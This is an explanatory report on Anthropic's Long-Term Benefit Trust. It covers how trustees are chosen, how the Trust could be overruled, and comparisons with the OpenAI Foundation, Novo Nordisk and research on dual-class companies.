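### How Anthropic's trustees choose their successors

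When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) presented the appointment as a decision of the Trust, not of the company.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes one-year terms for trustees, so they can easily replace a colleague by choosing someone else when the term ends. If a majority vote is enough, three of the five could replace the other two within a year without accusing them of anything. This helps if a trustee stops paying attention, but it also means that a trustee who regularly disagrees with the others can easily lose their place.

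Anthropic and its shareholders have no regular vote on the trustees. A court can remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust, and the company and certain large shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. To do so, they would have to show that a trustee had broken its terms, not just that they disagreed with the trustee's choice of directors.

An even number of trustees could cause a deadlock. In October 2026, one of the five seats was empty, according to Lichtenberg. If the remaining four split evenly over a new director, the Trust could not act unless its agreement provides a way to break the tie. They could avoid this by filling the fifth seat, but they might split over that too.

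### Conflicting accounts of how to overrule the Trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it expected the trustees to make most changes to the Trust by agreement with the company's board or shareholders. What Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power over more board seats, because Anthropic expected the structure to need less correction over time and mistakes to become more serious.

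Accounts of how this works have differed since then, partly because they describe different documents:

| Date | Source | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Anthropic | A large majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees |
| Before the listing | Press reports | The majority needed is 85% of shareholder votes |
| 7 October 2026 | loops | The charter has no override |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic | The Trust "generally" elects and removes most directors |
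| 28 October 2026 | Mowshowitz | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |

The 85% figure is compatible with the October reading of the charter. Section IV(D)4(b) of that charter allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary common share, but only with the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. A pseudonymous writer, loops, concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was then private. An 85% rule could have been in that agreement all along. Anthropic has since replaced the charter with a new one for the listing.

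The disagreement between the 85% figure and Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement is more serious. If the Trust could still lose its power only through 85% of the general vote, the founders would need another 26 percentage points beyond the roughly 59% they control, which includes their own Class A shares. All Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the vote, so the founders would need support from the holders of another 51% of those shares. Employees could provide that by themselves only if they owned more than half of Class A, which seems very unlikely at a company that has raised so much from outside investors.

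Suppose instead that Class F doesn't count and the threshold is 85% of Class A. The founders have about 19% of those shares and would need another 66%, which employees could hardly supply either. So if the founders and employees can overrule the Trust together, it must be under a different rule, and the new Class E shares are the obvious mechanism.

The registration statement's cover supports this reading but doesn't prove it. Anthropic says the Trust "generally" has authority over directors, which leaves room for exceptions. Class E shares would also have little purpose if the founders' 50.1% already settled every decision put to employees. Mowshowitz's account is therefore the most plausible description of the rules since the listing, and the 85% figure probably describes the earlier rules. The exact majorities depend on the new charter and the trust agreement.

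### What employees can vote on

According to the cover of the registration statement, employees' Class E shares can vote only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". These descriptions, Mowshowitz's reading and the tie-breaker role that Business Standard reported suggest that the votes mainly concern changes to the Trust and its powers. Employees cannot use Class E shares to elect directors, approve an ordinary merger or decide whether to release a model.

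A separate employee vote would give Anthropic a way to overrule the trustees without letting the founders dissolve the Trust alone. The Trust could not restrain founders who had that power. But if nobody could overrule the trustees, a few people who choose their own successors could badly mismanage the company and stay in power. It is reasonable to ask for employees' agreement because they know the company well and live with the results.

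But employees are not independent of the people they would be judging. Their managers decide their pay and promotions, and many own shares whose value could fall if the Trust delayed a product. The company also decides whom to hire, so it shapes the electorate over time. OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly supported Altman against the nonprofit's board in 2023. If Anthropic's staff reacted the same way, the founders could overrule the Trust in the kind of dispute they created it for.

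Anthropic's employees might behave differently from OpenAI's. Some joined because they worry about AI's dangers, and they could side with trustees who had a good argument about a specific risk. They would also have a formal vote, which OpenAI's staff did not, so they could reject the founders' proposal without threatening to resign.

### If the Trust replaced directors over the founders' objection

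On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker asked who could say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Suppose the trustees decide that the board is responding too slowly to evidence that a new model is dangerous. They remove two of their directors, elect two replacements and fill their vacant fourth seat, with the extra approval that one of their seats requires. The new board votes four to three to delay the model for six months. It then dismisses Dario Amodei as chief executive because he opposes the delay. All seven founders want to reverse both decisions.

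| What the founders try | Who decides | Would it work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote out the Trust's directors | The Trust | No |
| Order the board to release the model | The board | No |
| Amend the charter to cancel Class T | The board, then shareholders, with a separate vote for Class T | No |
| Overrule the Trust with employees | Probably the founders and Class E | Yes, with enough employees |
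| Block a merger that the new board wants | Founder LLC | Yes, but Amodei stays dismissed |

An ordinary charter amendment fails because the new board won't propose it. Even if the board did, the Trust could block it in the separate Class T vote.

Writing an override into the charter or the trust agreement in advance avoids both problems. Delaware law lets a charter make a share's rights depend on a later event, such as a vote. If the charter provides that Class T loses its power after a certain vote, the founders can use that rule without amending anything.

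The result then depends on what counts as enough employee support. Suppose there are 1,000 Class E votes, all seven founders support an override, and employees cast 700 votes, 450 for the override and 250 against.

| Possible rule for employees | Votes needed | Would 450 be enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of votes cast | 351 | Yes |
| Majority of all Class E votes | 501 | No |
| Two thirds of votes cast | 467 | No |
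| Two thirds of all Class E votes | 667 | No |

A rule based on all Class E votes protects the Trust much better than one based on votes cast, because employees who are undecided or afraid to take sides help the trustees by not voting. If only votes cast count, a determined minority of the staff could end the Trust's control. In this example, 45% of the Class E votes would be enough.

The trustees could probably replace their directors in a day by signing a written consent. A vote of thousands of employees would take longer, even if the founders were well prepared. Meanwhile, the new board would be in charge and could make its case to the staff and appoint an interim chief executive who supported the delay, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023. If the board tried to win by dismissing employees who opposed it, the founders could challenge the dismissals in court, where judges are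 suspicious of directors who interfere with a vote in order to stay in power.

If the override succeeded, the founders could bring Amodei back and release the model. The Trust would then have delayed the release by a few weeks or months and forced a public argument about the risk. That could still be valuable, for example if it gave regulators or customers time to react. But trustees who expected to lose might avoid the dispute and settle for a weaker condition the founders could accept, such as more testing before the release.

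### What happens if Class T disappears

Anthropic planned for the possibility that the Trust's special stock goes away. According to KSL, the aim given in the registration statement is to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The company would remain a PBC in that case. Even if someone who didn't share its mission acquired the Class T stock, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

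The Trust's four seats would presumably join the other three in the general vote. Who controls the board would then depend on whether the founders' Class F share still exists:

| Special shares that remain | Who elects the directors | How soon shareholders could replace the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class T and Class F | The Trust elects four, the founders three | Both would have to act |
| Class F only | The founders elect all seven | At one annual meeting, or sooner if the charter allows |
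| Class T only | The Trust elects four, Class A three | Class A could never elect a majority |
| Neither | Class A elects all seven | Two annual meetings, because the board is staggered |

If only Class F were left, four of the seven founders could choose the whole board. They would have roughly the power that Page and Brin have at Alphabet, but would need to own much less of the company. Anthropic would still count as a controlled company.

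If neither share remained, Anthropic would be an ordinary listed company with a staggered board. Unless a new shareholder acquired a majority, it would lose its exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules and would have to remove Daniela Amodei or any other manager from the nominating committee. An activist investor could then win board seats, as Engine No. 1 did at ExxonMobil.

The PBC provisions are a weak substitute for the Trust, because they are hard to enforce in court and easier to remove than they used to be. Delaware once required two thirds of the votes to turn a PBC into an ordinary company, but lowered the threshold to a majority in 2020. If the Trust were gone and Anthropic's charter required nothing more, a board chosen by the founders could propose the change and the founders could pass it with their 50.1%.

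The founders have given no sign that they want to do this, and the company's mission helps it recruit. The risk would be greater once others had replaced them in Founder LLC. The Trust's four directors can now prevent the change by refusing to propose it.

### How the two designs compare

On paper, the Foundation's control over OpenAI's board is more secure than the Trust's control over Anthropic's. The Foundation can lose control only if its own directors agree or a court intervenes, while the Trust can probably lose it against the trustees' wishes. OpenAI's investors have less power over the Foundation than Anthropic's founders and employees have over the Trust.

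| Question | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses its members? | Its directors | Its trustees |
| How can colleagues replace a member? | By removing them | By not re-electing them after a year |
| Who can end its special power? | Its own board, with other approvals for a charter change | Probably the founders and employees, even if the trustees object |
| Who can sue its members for breaking the rules? | Chiefly two attorneys general | Anthropic and some large shareholders |
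| How fast can it replace directors? | Immediately | Immediately, for up to four seats |

The difference matters less if the Foundation's directors don't want to use their power. Most of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be judging their own work, while an Anthropic trustee who votes to replace a director is judging someone else's. This separation also makes Anthropic's trustees more likely to get into a serious dispute with the company, and so more likely to need protection from an override.

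If the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Trust lost its power to choose directors, that power could be hard to restore. If the Foundation let holders of ordinary shares elect OpenAI Group's directors, it could not take back that right without the investors' votes, unless a court cancelled the deal. At Anthropic, the founders could in theory recreate the Trust's share after an override, because they would then control both the board and the general vote, but nobody else could force them to do so.

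Guardians like these have few precedents. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a 2026 Harvard Law School paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, discusses them. According to Fortune's article on the paper, only three companies have ever given a mission guardian power to override investors in a for-profit business. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own members. The two sides later fought over the brand's political activism, and the independent board accused Unilever of dismissing Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, because of it. In December 2025, the brand's new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, introduced a nine-year term limit that made the independent board's chair ineligible to stay. Ben & Jerry's guardians relied on a contract with the brand's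 shareholder, whereas the Foundation and the Trust hold voting shares of their own.

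## Do companies behave differently when outside shareholders cannot replace the board?

They do in some ways, but researchers have not found one consistent effect. Young companies with a founder whom outside shareholders cannot remove are often worth more than similar companies with equal votes per share, though the advantage tends to disappear after about seven years. The research covers profits and share prices, not spending on safety, and offers little evidence about people who control a company but have no money at stake in it, such as the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors.

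### The case for protecting a board

Shareholders can judge this quarter's revenue more easily than a ten-year project, so a board that fears being replaced has a reason to favour quick results. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) describes a model by two finance professors, Thomas Chemmanur and Yawen Jiao, in which a founder chooses between a project that shows good results quickly and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. If all shares have equal votes, poor early results can start a fight for control, so the founder may pick the quick project. Giving the founder extra votes removes that threat, but it also lets a founder with little talent stop trying.

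Safety work can look like a disappointing project. If a lab delays a model for three months, its next accounts show the lost revenue but not any disaster the delay prevented. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a hypothetical launch for which the company has already promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more tests, the sales team wants to go ahead, and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter. Directors whom shareholders cannot remove can side with the safety team with less risk of losing their seats.

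Some law professors and founders defend protection on similar grounds. Zohar Goshen of Columbia and Assaf Hamdani of Tel Aviv University argued in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) that founders need secure control to pursue plans whose value investors cannot yet see. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave a similar reason for Google's two classes of shares when it listed in 2004. Anthropic's leaders also worry about harm to the public. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and said that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

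Elon Musk has argued more bluntly for protection from removal at Tesla, where every share has one vote. He said he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" there if he could then be "ousted because of some asinine recommendations from ISS and Glass Lewis", the two main voting advisers. A founder with such protection can use it either to slow down a dangerous project or to press on with one.

### The case against it

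Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard and Kobi Kastiel of Tel Aviv University argue that the best person to run a company when it lists may be the wrong person twenty years later. In 2017 they proposed that extra votes should expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders agree to extend them. They also worry that founders who sell shares but keep their votes bear less and less of the cost of their decisions.

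Suppose a founder can make the company spend $250 on something worth $100 to the founder and nothing to anyone else. With a 44% stake, the founder bears $110 of the cost and loses $10. After selling down to 34%, the founder bears only $85 and gains $15. The other shareholders then bear $165 and cannot vote the founder out.

Directors who have less to fear from shareholders may also end up answering to nobody, a concern that applies especially to companies with a public mission. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and his Harvard colleague Roberto Tallarita doubted that such directors would look after workers, customers and the public, who cannot remove them either. Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation overcome this objection only if the people who run them are willing to replace directors.

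Investor groups mostly want equal votes for each share, or at least a time limit on unequal ones. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds, asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to make newly listed companies end unequal voting within seven years. Nasdaq still has no such rule, as the listings of SpaceX and Anthropic show. S&P Dow Jones Indices stopped adding companies with several share classes to the S&P 500 in 2017, but lifted the ban in 2023.

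Fund managers also express their objections when they vote on directors. Laura Field and Michelle Lowry, whose work Adams and Ferreira review, found that mutual funds were less likely to support directors at newly listed dual-class companies, especially where insiders' share of the votes far exceeded their share of ownership. But Lichtenberg points out that dual-class structures are particularly common among the companies most investors want to own, usually technology firms. A fund that refused to buy dual-class companies would miss some of the largest in the market.

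### How dual-class companies perform after listing

Unequal voting rights have become much more common. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 37 dual-class companies among 90 American listings in 2025, or 41%, compared with about 10% overall since 1980. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 were dual-class.

Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, also calculated what investors earned on 9,253 companies that listed between 1980 and 2024. He measured returns from the first day's closing price until three years had passed, the shares stopped trading or the data ended in December 2025, whichever came first. The last column compares each company with an established company with a similar market value and ratio of book value to price.

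| Type of company | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

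Dual-class technology companies did far better than single-class ones. In other industries, the gap almost disappears when similar companies are compared, which suggests that unequal votes alone don't produce high returns.

The two groups of technology companies also went public at different times. Nearly half of the dual-class companies went public between 2015 and 2024, compared with only 7% of the single-class ones. About a fifth of the single-class companies went public in 1999 and 2000, around the peak of the dot-com boom, compared with an eighth of the dual-class ones. Adjusting for the whole market's return only partly corrects for this, because technology shares fell much further than the market when the boom ended.

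Investors who expect a founder to waste money can pay less for the shares at the start and still earn a normal return, so good returns don't prove that they are happy with the structure either. In a study of 2,622 companies that listed between 1990 and 1998, the 253 dual-class companies sold for less relative to their earnings, but their later returns were not unusually low. The founders and other insiders who sold shares at the lower price had in effect paid for their control. A 2020 review of American studies, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also found lower valuations on average, but better operating results and returns at least as good as those of similar companies.

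### What happens as they age

Three years is too short to test the claim that protection becomes more harmful over time. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste followed companies for longer. They matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies in the same industry that had similar assets and profits. They compared the pairs using Tobin's q, which is a company's market value relative to the value of its assets.

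At the end of the year they listed, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the matched companies, a premium of about 14%. After the researchers controlled for other differences, the premium lasted through the sixth year and became a discount of about 0.2 from the seventh. Only companies whose founder-managers were younger than 49 had a clear premium at the start.

Insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34% over the first eight years, and the gap between their votes and their ownership grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount appeared mainly at companies where this gap had widened, which supports Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument for a time limit.

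Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely reached a similar conclusion after studying 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Young dual-class companies traded at a premium of about 9% over single-class companies, but lost it as they matured. Their profit margins, productivity and innovation also weakened relative to single-class companies. When mature companies announced a switch to a single class of shares, their share prices rose by about 4.4% more than expected, while young companies saw no such gain. But only 15% of the dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015 had switched by the end of the study. Most of the expiry clauses in their charters took effect only if the controller sold or transferred shares, so controllers could avoid them by keeping their shares.

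Researchers disagree about whether protected chief executives keep their jobs longer. The study of listings in the 1990s found that dual-class companies replaced their chief executives slightly less often, and that poor profits had less effect on whether they did. Adams and Ferreira studied 3,290 companies that listed from 2000 to 2025 and found no evidence that chief executives stayed longer at dual-class companies. Founders who control the votes can dismiss a chief executive they hired, so their control doesn't always protect the person running the company.

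### Why these studies cannot settle the question

Founders negotiate for unequal voting rights, and their position is strongest when investors are competing to buy. Reena Aggarwal and colleagues studied nearly 6,000 American listings and found that founders were more likely to keep control when private funding was plentiful. A sought-after company may therefore get both a high valuation and the share structure its founder wants, even if the structure adds nothing to its value.

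It is also hard to separate the effect of the votes from the effect of the people who hold them. In one sample of large American companies, founding families held the high-vote shares at 89% of dual-class firms. If those firms did well, the family's skill or large investment could have been the reason.

Belgium's 1934 ban on dual-class shares is closer to an experiment, because companies could not choose whether to keep them. Moortgat and colleagues found that investors welcomed the ban at companies that had added a second class after their founding, but reacted slightly negatively at companies that had two classes from the start. That fits the idea that the structure suits some companies better than others, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

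None of this research measures whether a company kept its promises to the public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because the company must balance their interests against its mission. In a study of share values, that discount would count as poor performance, even if Anthropic was doing exactly what its charter requires. The founders in these studies also usually owned a large part of their companies, whereas Anthropic's trustees own no part of Anthropic.

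### Companies owned by foundations

Danish companies offer a better comparison with OpenAI, because nonprofit foundations have controlled some of the largest for decades, including the shipping group Maersk and the brewer Carlsberg. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and colleagues compared Danish companies owned by foundations with those that had other owners. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, survived longer and changed their managers less often. These findings support the argument about long horizons, although fewer changes of manager could also mean that foundations are slow to remove bad managers.

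Thomsen and Henry Hansmann of Yale had earlier studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that companies performed better when there was more distance between the foundation's board and the company's managers. They suggested that distance helps a foundation's directors judge the company as an outside owner would. OpenAI has chosen the opposite arrangement, in which the foundation's board and the company's board largely overlap.

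Selection is a problem here too, because the companies founders leave to foundations tend to be successful already, and a foundation whose company fails early may never enter the data. Danish foundations also usually aim to keep their companies healthy, while the OpenAI Foundation may one day have to restrain its company for the public's sake. Good financial results in Denmark are weak evidence that the OpenAI Foundation would do that.

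### How a foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board

In the autumn of 2025, the nonprofit Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out most of the board of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation owns an investment company that held 28.05% of Novo Nordisk's share capital and 77.28% of its votes in November 2024, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. The other shareholders owned about 72% of the company but had less than a quarter of the votes.

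The dispute was about business. Wegovy had made Novo Nordisk Europe's most valuable company, but the company then lost ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly. Its share price fell, and it issued several profit warnings and replaced its chief executive. BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025) reports that Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chairman and a former chief executive of the company, blamed the board for reacting too slowly in the United States.

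The board, led by Helge Lund, offered to add a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the board and the foundation could not agree and that the board would call a special shareholder meeting. Lund would not stand for election, and neither would the vice chair or five other independent directors. Lund said the board had taken into account that the foundation held a majority of the votes.

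At the meeting on 14 November, the seven directors stepped down and shareholders elected Sørensen as chair and Cees de Jong as vice chair, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). Only one of the eight directors elected by shareholders stayed, along with four elected by employees.

| Group on the old board | Directors | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent directors, including the chair and vice chair | 7 | All left |
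| Non-independent director elected by shareholders | 1 | Stayed |
| Directors elected by employees | 4 | Stayed |

Some investors protested, partly because Sørensen would chair both the foundation and the company. But they could not win a vote, and the old directors had given up before one took place. The foundation therefore had real power over the board, unlike a charity that only collects dividends and makes grants.

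Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced board members to improve the company's commercial performance. This fit its purpose, which includes giving the business a stable basis as well as supporting science and humanitarian work. But the case doesn't show that a foundation would replace a board for harming the public to make more money. Novo Nordisk's foundation also removed other people, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors would have to remove themselves from the company's board. Bret Taylor already chairs both OpenAI boards, the kind of dual role that Novo Nordisk's investors objected to.

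### Do protected missions drift towards profit?

A company can drift from its mission even if nobody changes its charter. An AI lab has to earn more to pay for its computing contracts, and staff paid in shares lose money when growth slows. As the lab expands, it hires more people who are there for the job rather than the mission. Directors hear mostly from the lab's managers and employees, and may gradually come to see growth as the mission.

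Ellen Aprill, a law professor who has written about OpenAI's structure, sees this danger in its overlapping boards. When the same people oversee the charity and the company, she told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

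OpenAI's history is the best evidence for the theory. Staff and Microsoft helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, and the company abolished its profit caps two years later. Its leaders also planned to end the nonprofit's control, and dropped that plan only while two attorneys general were examining it. Governance structures can limit drift, but at OpenAI much of the resistance came from public officials.

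The evidence about Anthropic is more mixed. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October 2026 filing that the company was playing down AI's dangers and its willingness to pay for safety. Its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its competitors if it failed at this. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

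Anthropic's chief executive disputes this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission. To test that claim, outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic gave up with each decision and whether it would have made the same decision anyway for business reasons.

Competition could also explain much of what looks like drift. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, a lab may conclude that waiting would do little good. Sharma notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows for this kind of argument. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other companies' AI already creates, the board and the Trust must both approve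 the report.

A company still faces competitors when shareholders cannot replace its board, so taking away their votes removes only one source of pressure. The Trust's approval is a check on the argument that competitors would act anyway only if the trustees sometimes refuse. The trustees have not publicly overruled Anthropic's managers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they agree with the managers or are reluctant to challenge them.

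### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", not to respond to an incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

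Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, and dozens had already moved. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the training delay if necessary, and that Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American labs were rarely more than a few months apart.

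Amodei presented the delay as the company's decision, and neither Nolan nor Lotz mentions a vote by the board or the Trust. Managers can normally make such a decision themselves, so the case is not evidence that the Trust forced them to slow down.

Public shareholders had no vote on the delay and could not have replaced the directors for allowing it. Suing would also have been very difficult because the law protects a PBC's directors. A shareholder could try to enforce the trust agreement, but Sharma reports that outside investors must first hold at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year. On the rough estimate of 9 billion Class A shares, that is about 900 million shares, worth $75 billion at the offer price. Anyone who first bought in the offering cannot qualify before November 2027. They would also have to show that someone had broken the agreement, and a training delay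 would not break it.

Shareholders could still sell, but buyers pushed the share price up by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is not enough to tell whether they liked the delay, thought it less costly than they had feared, or were reacting to other news. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption.

Part of the delay may already have been public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus had disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month, also to protect a model from theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) dates that disclosure to 26 October. If this was the same delay, Anthropic began it before it had any public shareholders, and people who bought shares in the offering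 could have known about it.

The announcement counts against Mowshowitz's October conclusion that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. But an ordinary listed company could probably have done the same. Shareholders usually have to nominate new directors months before an annual meeting, so they could rarely stop a six-week delay even at a company where all shares carry equal votes. Anthropic's protection against shareholders replacing the board would matter much more if most of them wanted the board to go ahead and the delay lasted a year or cost the company the rest of Google's conditional investment.
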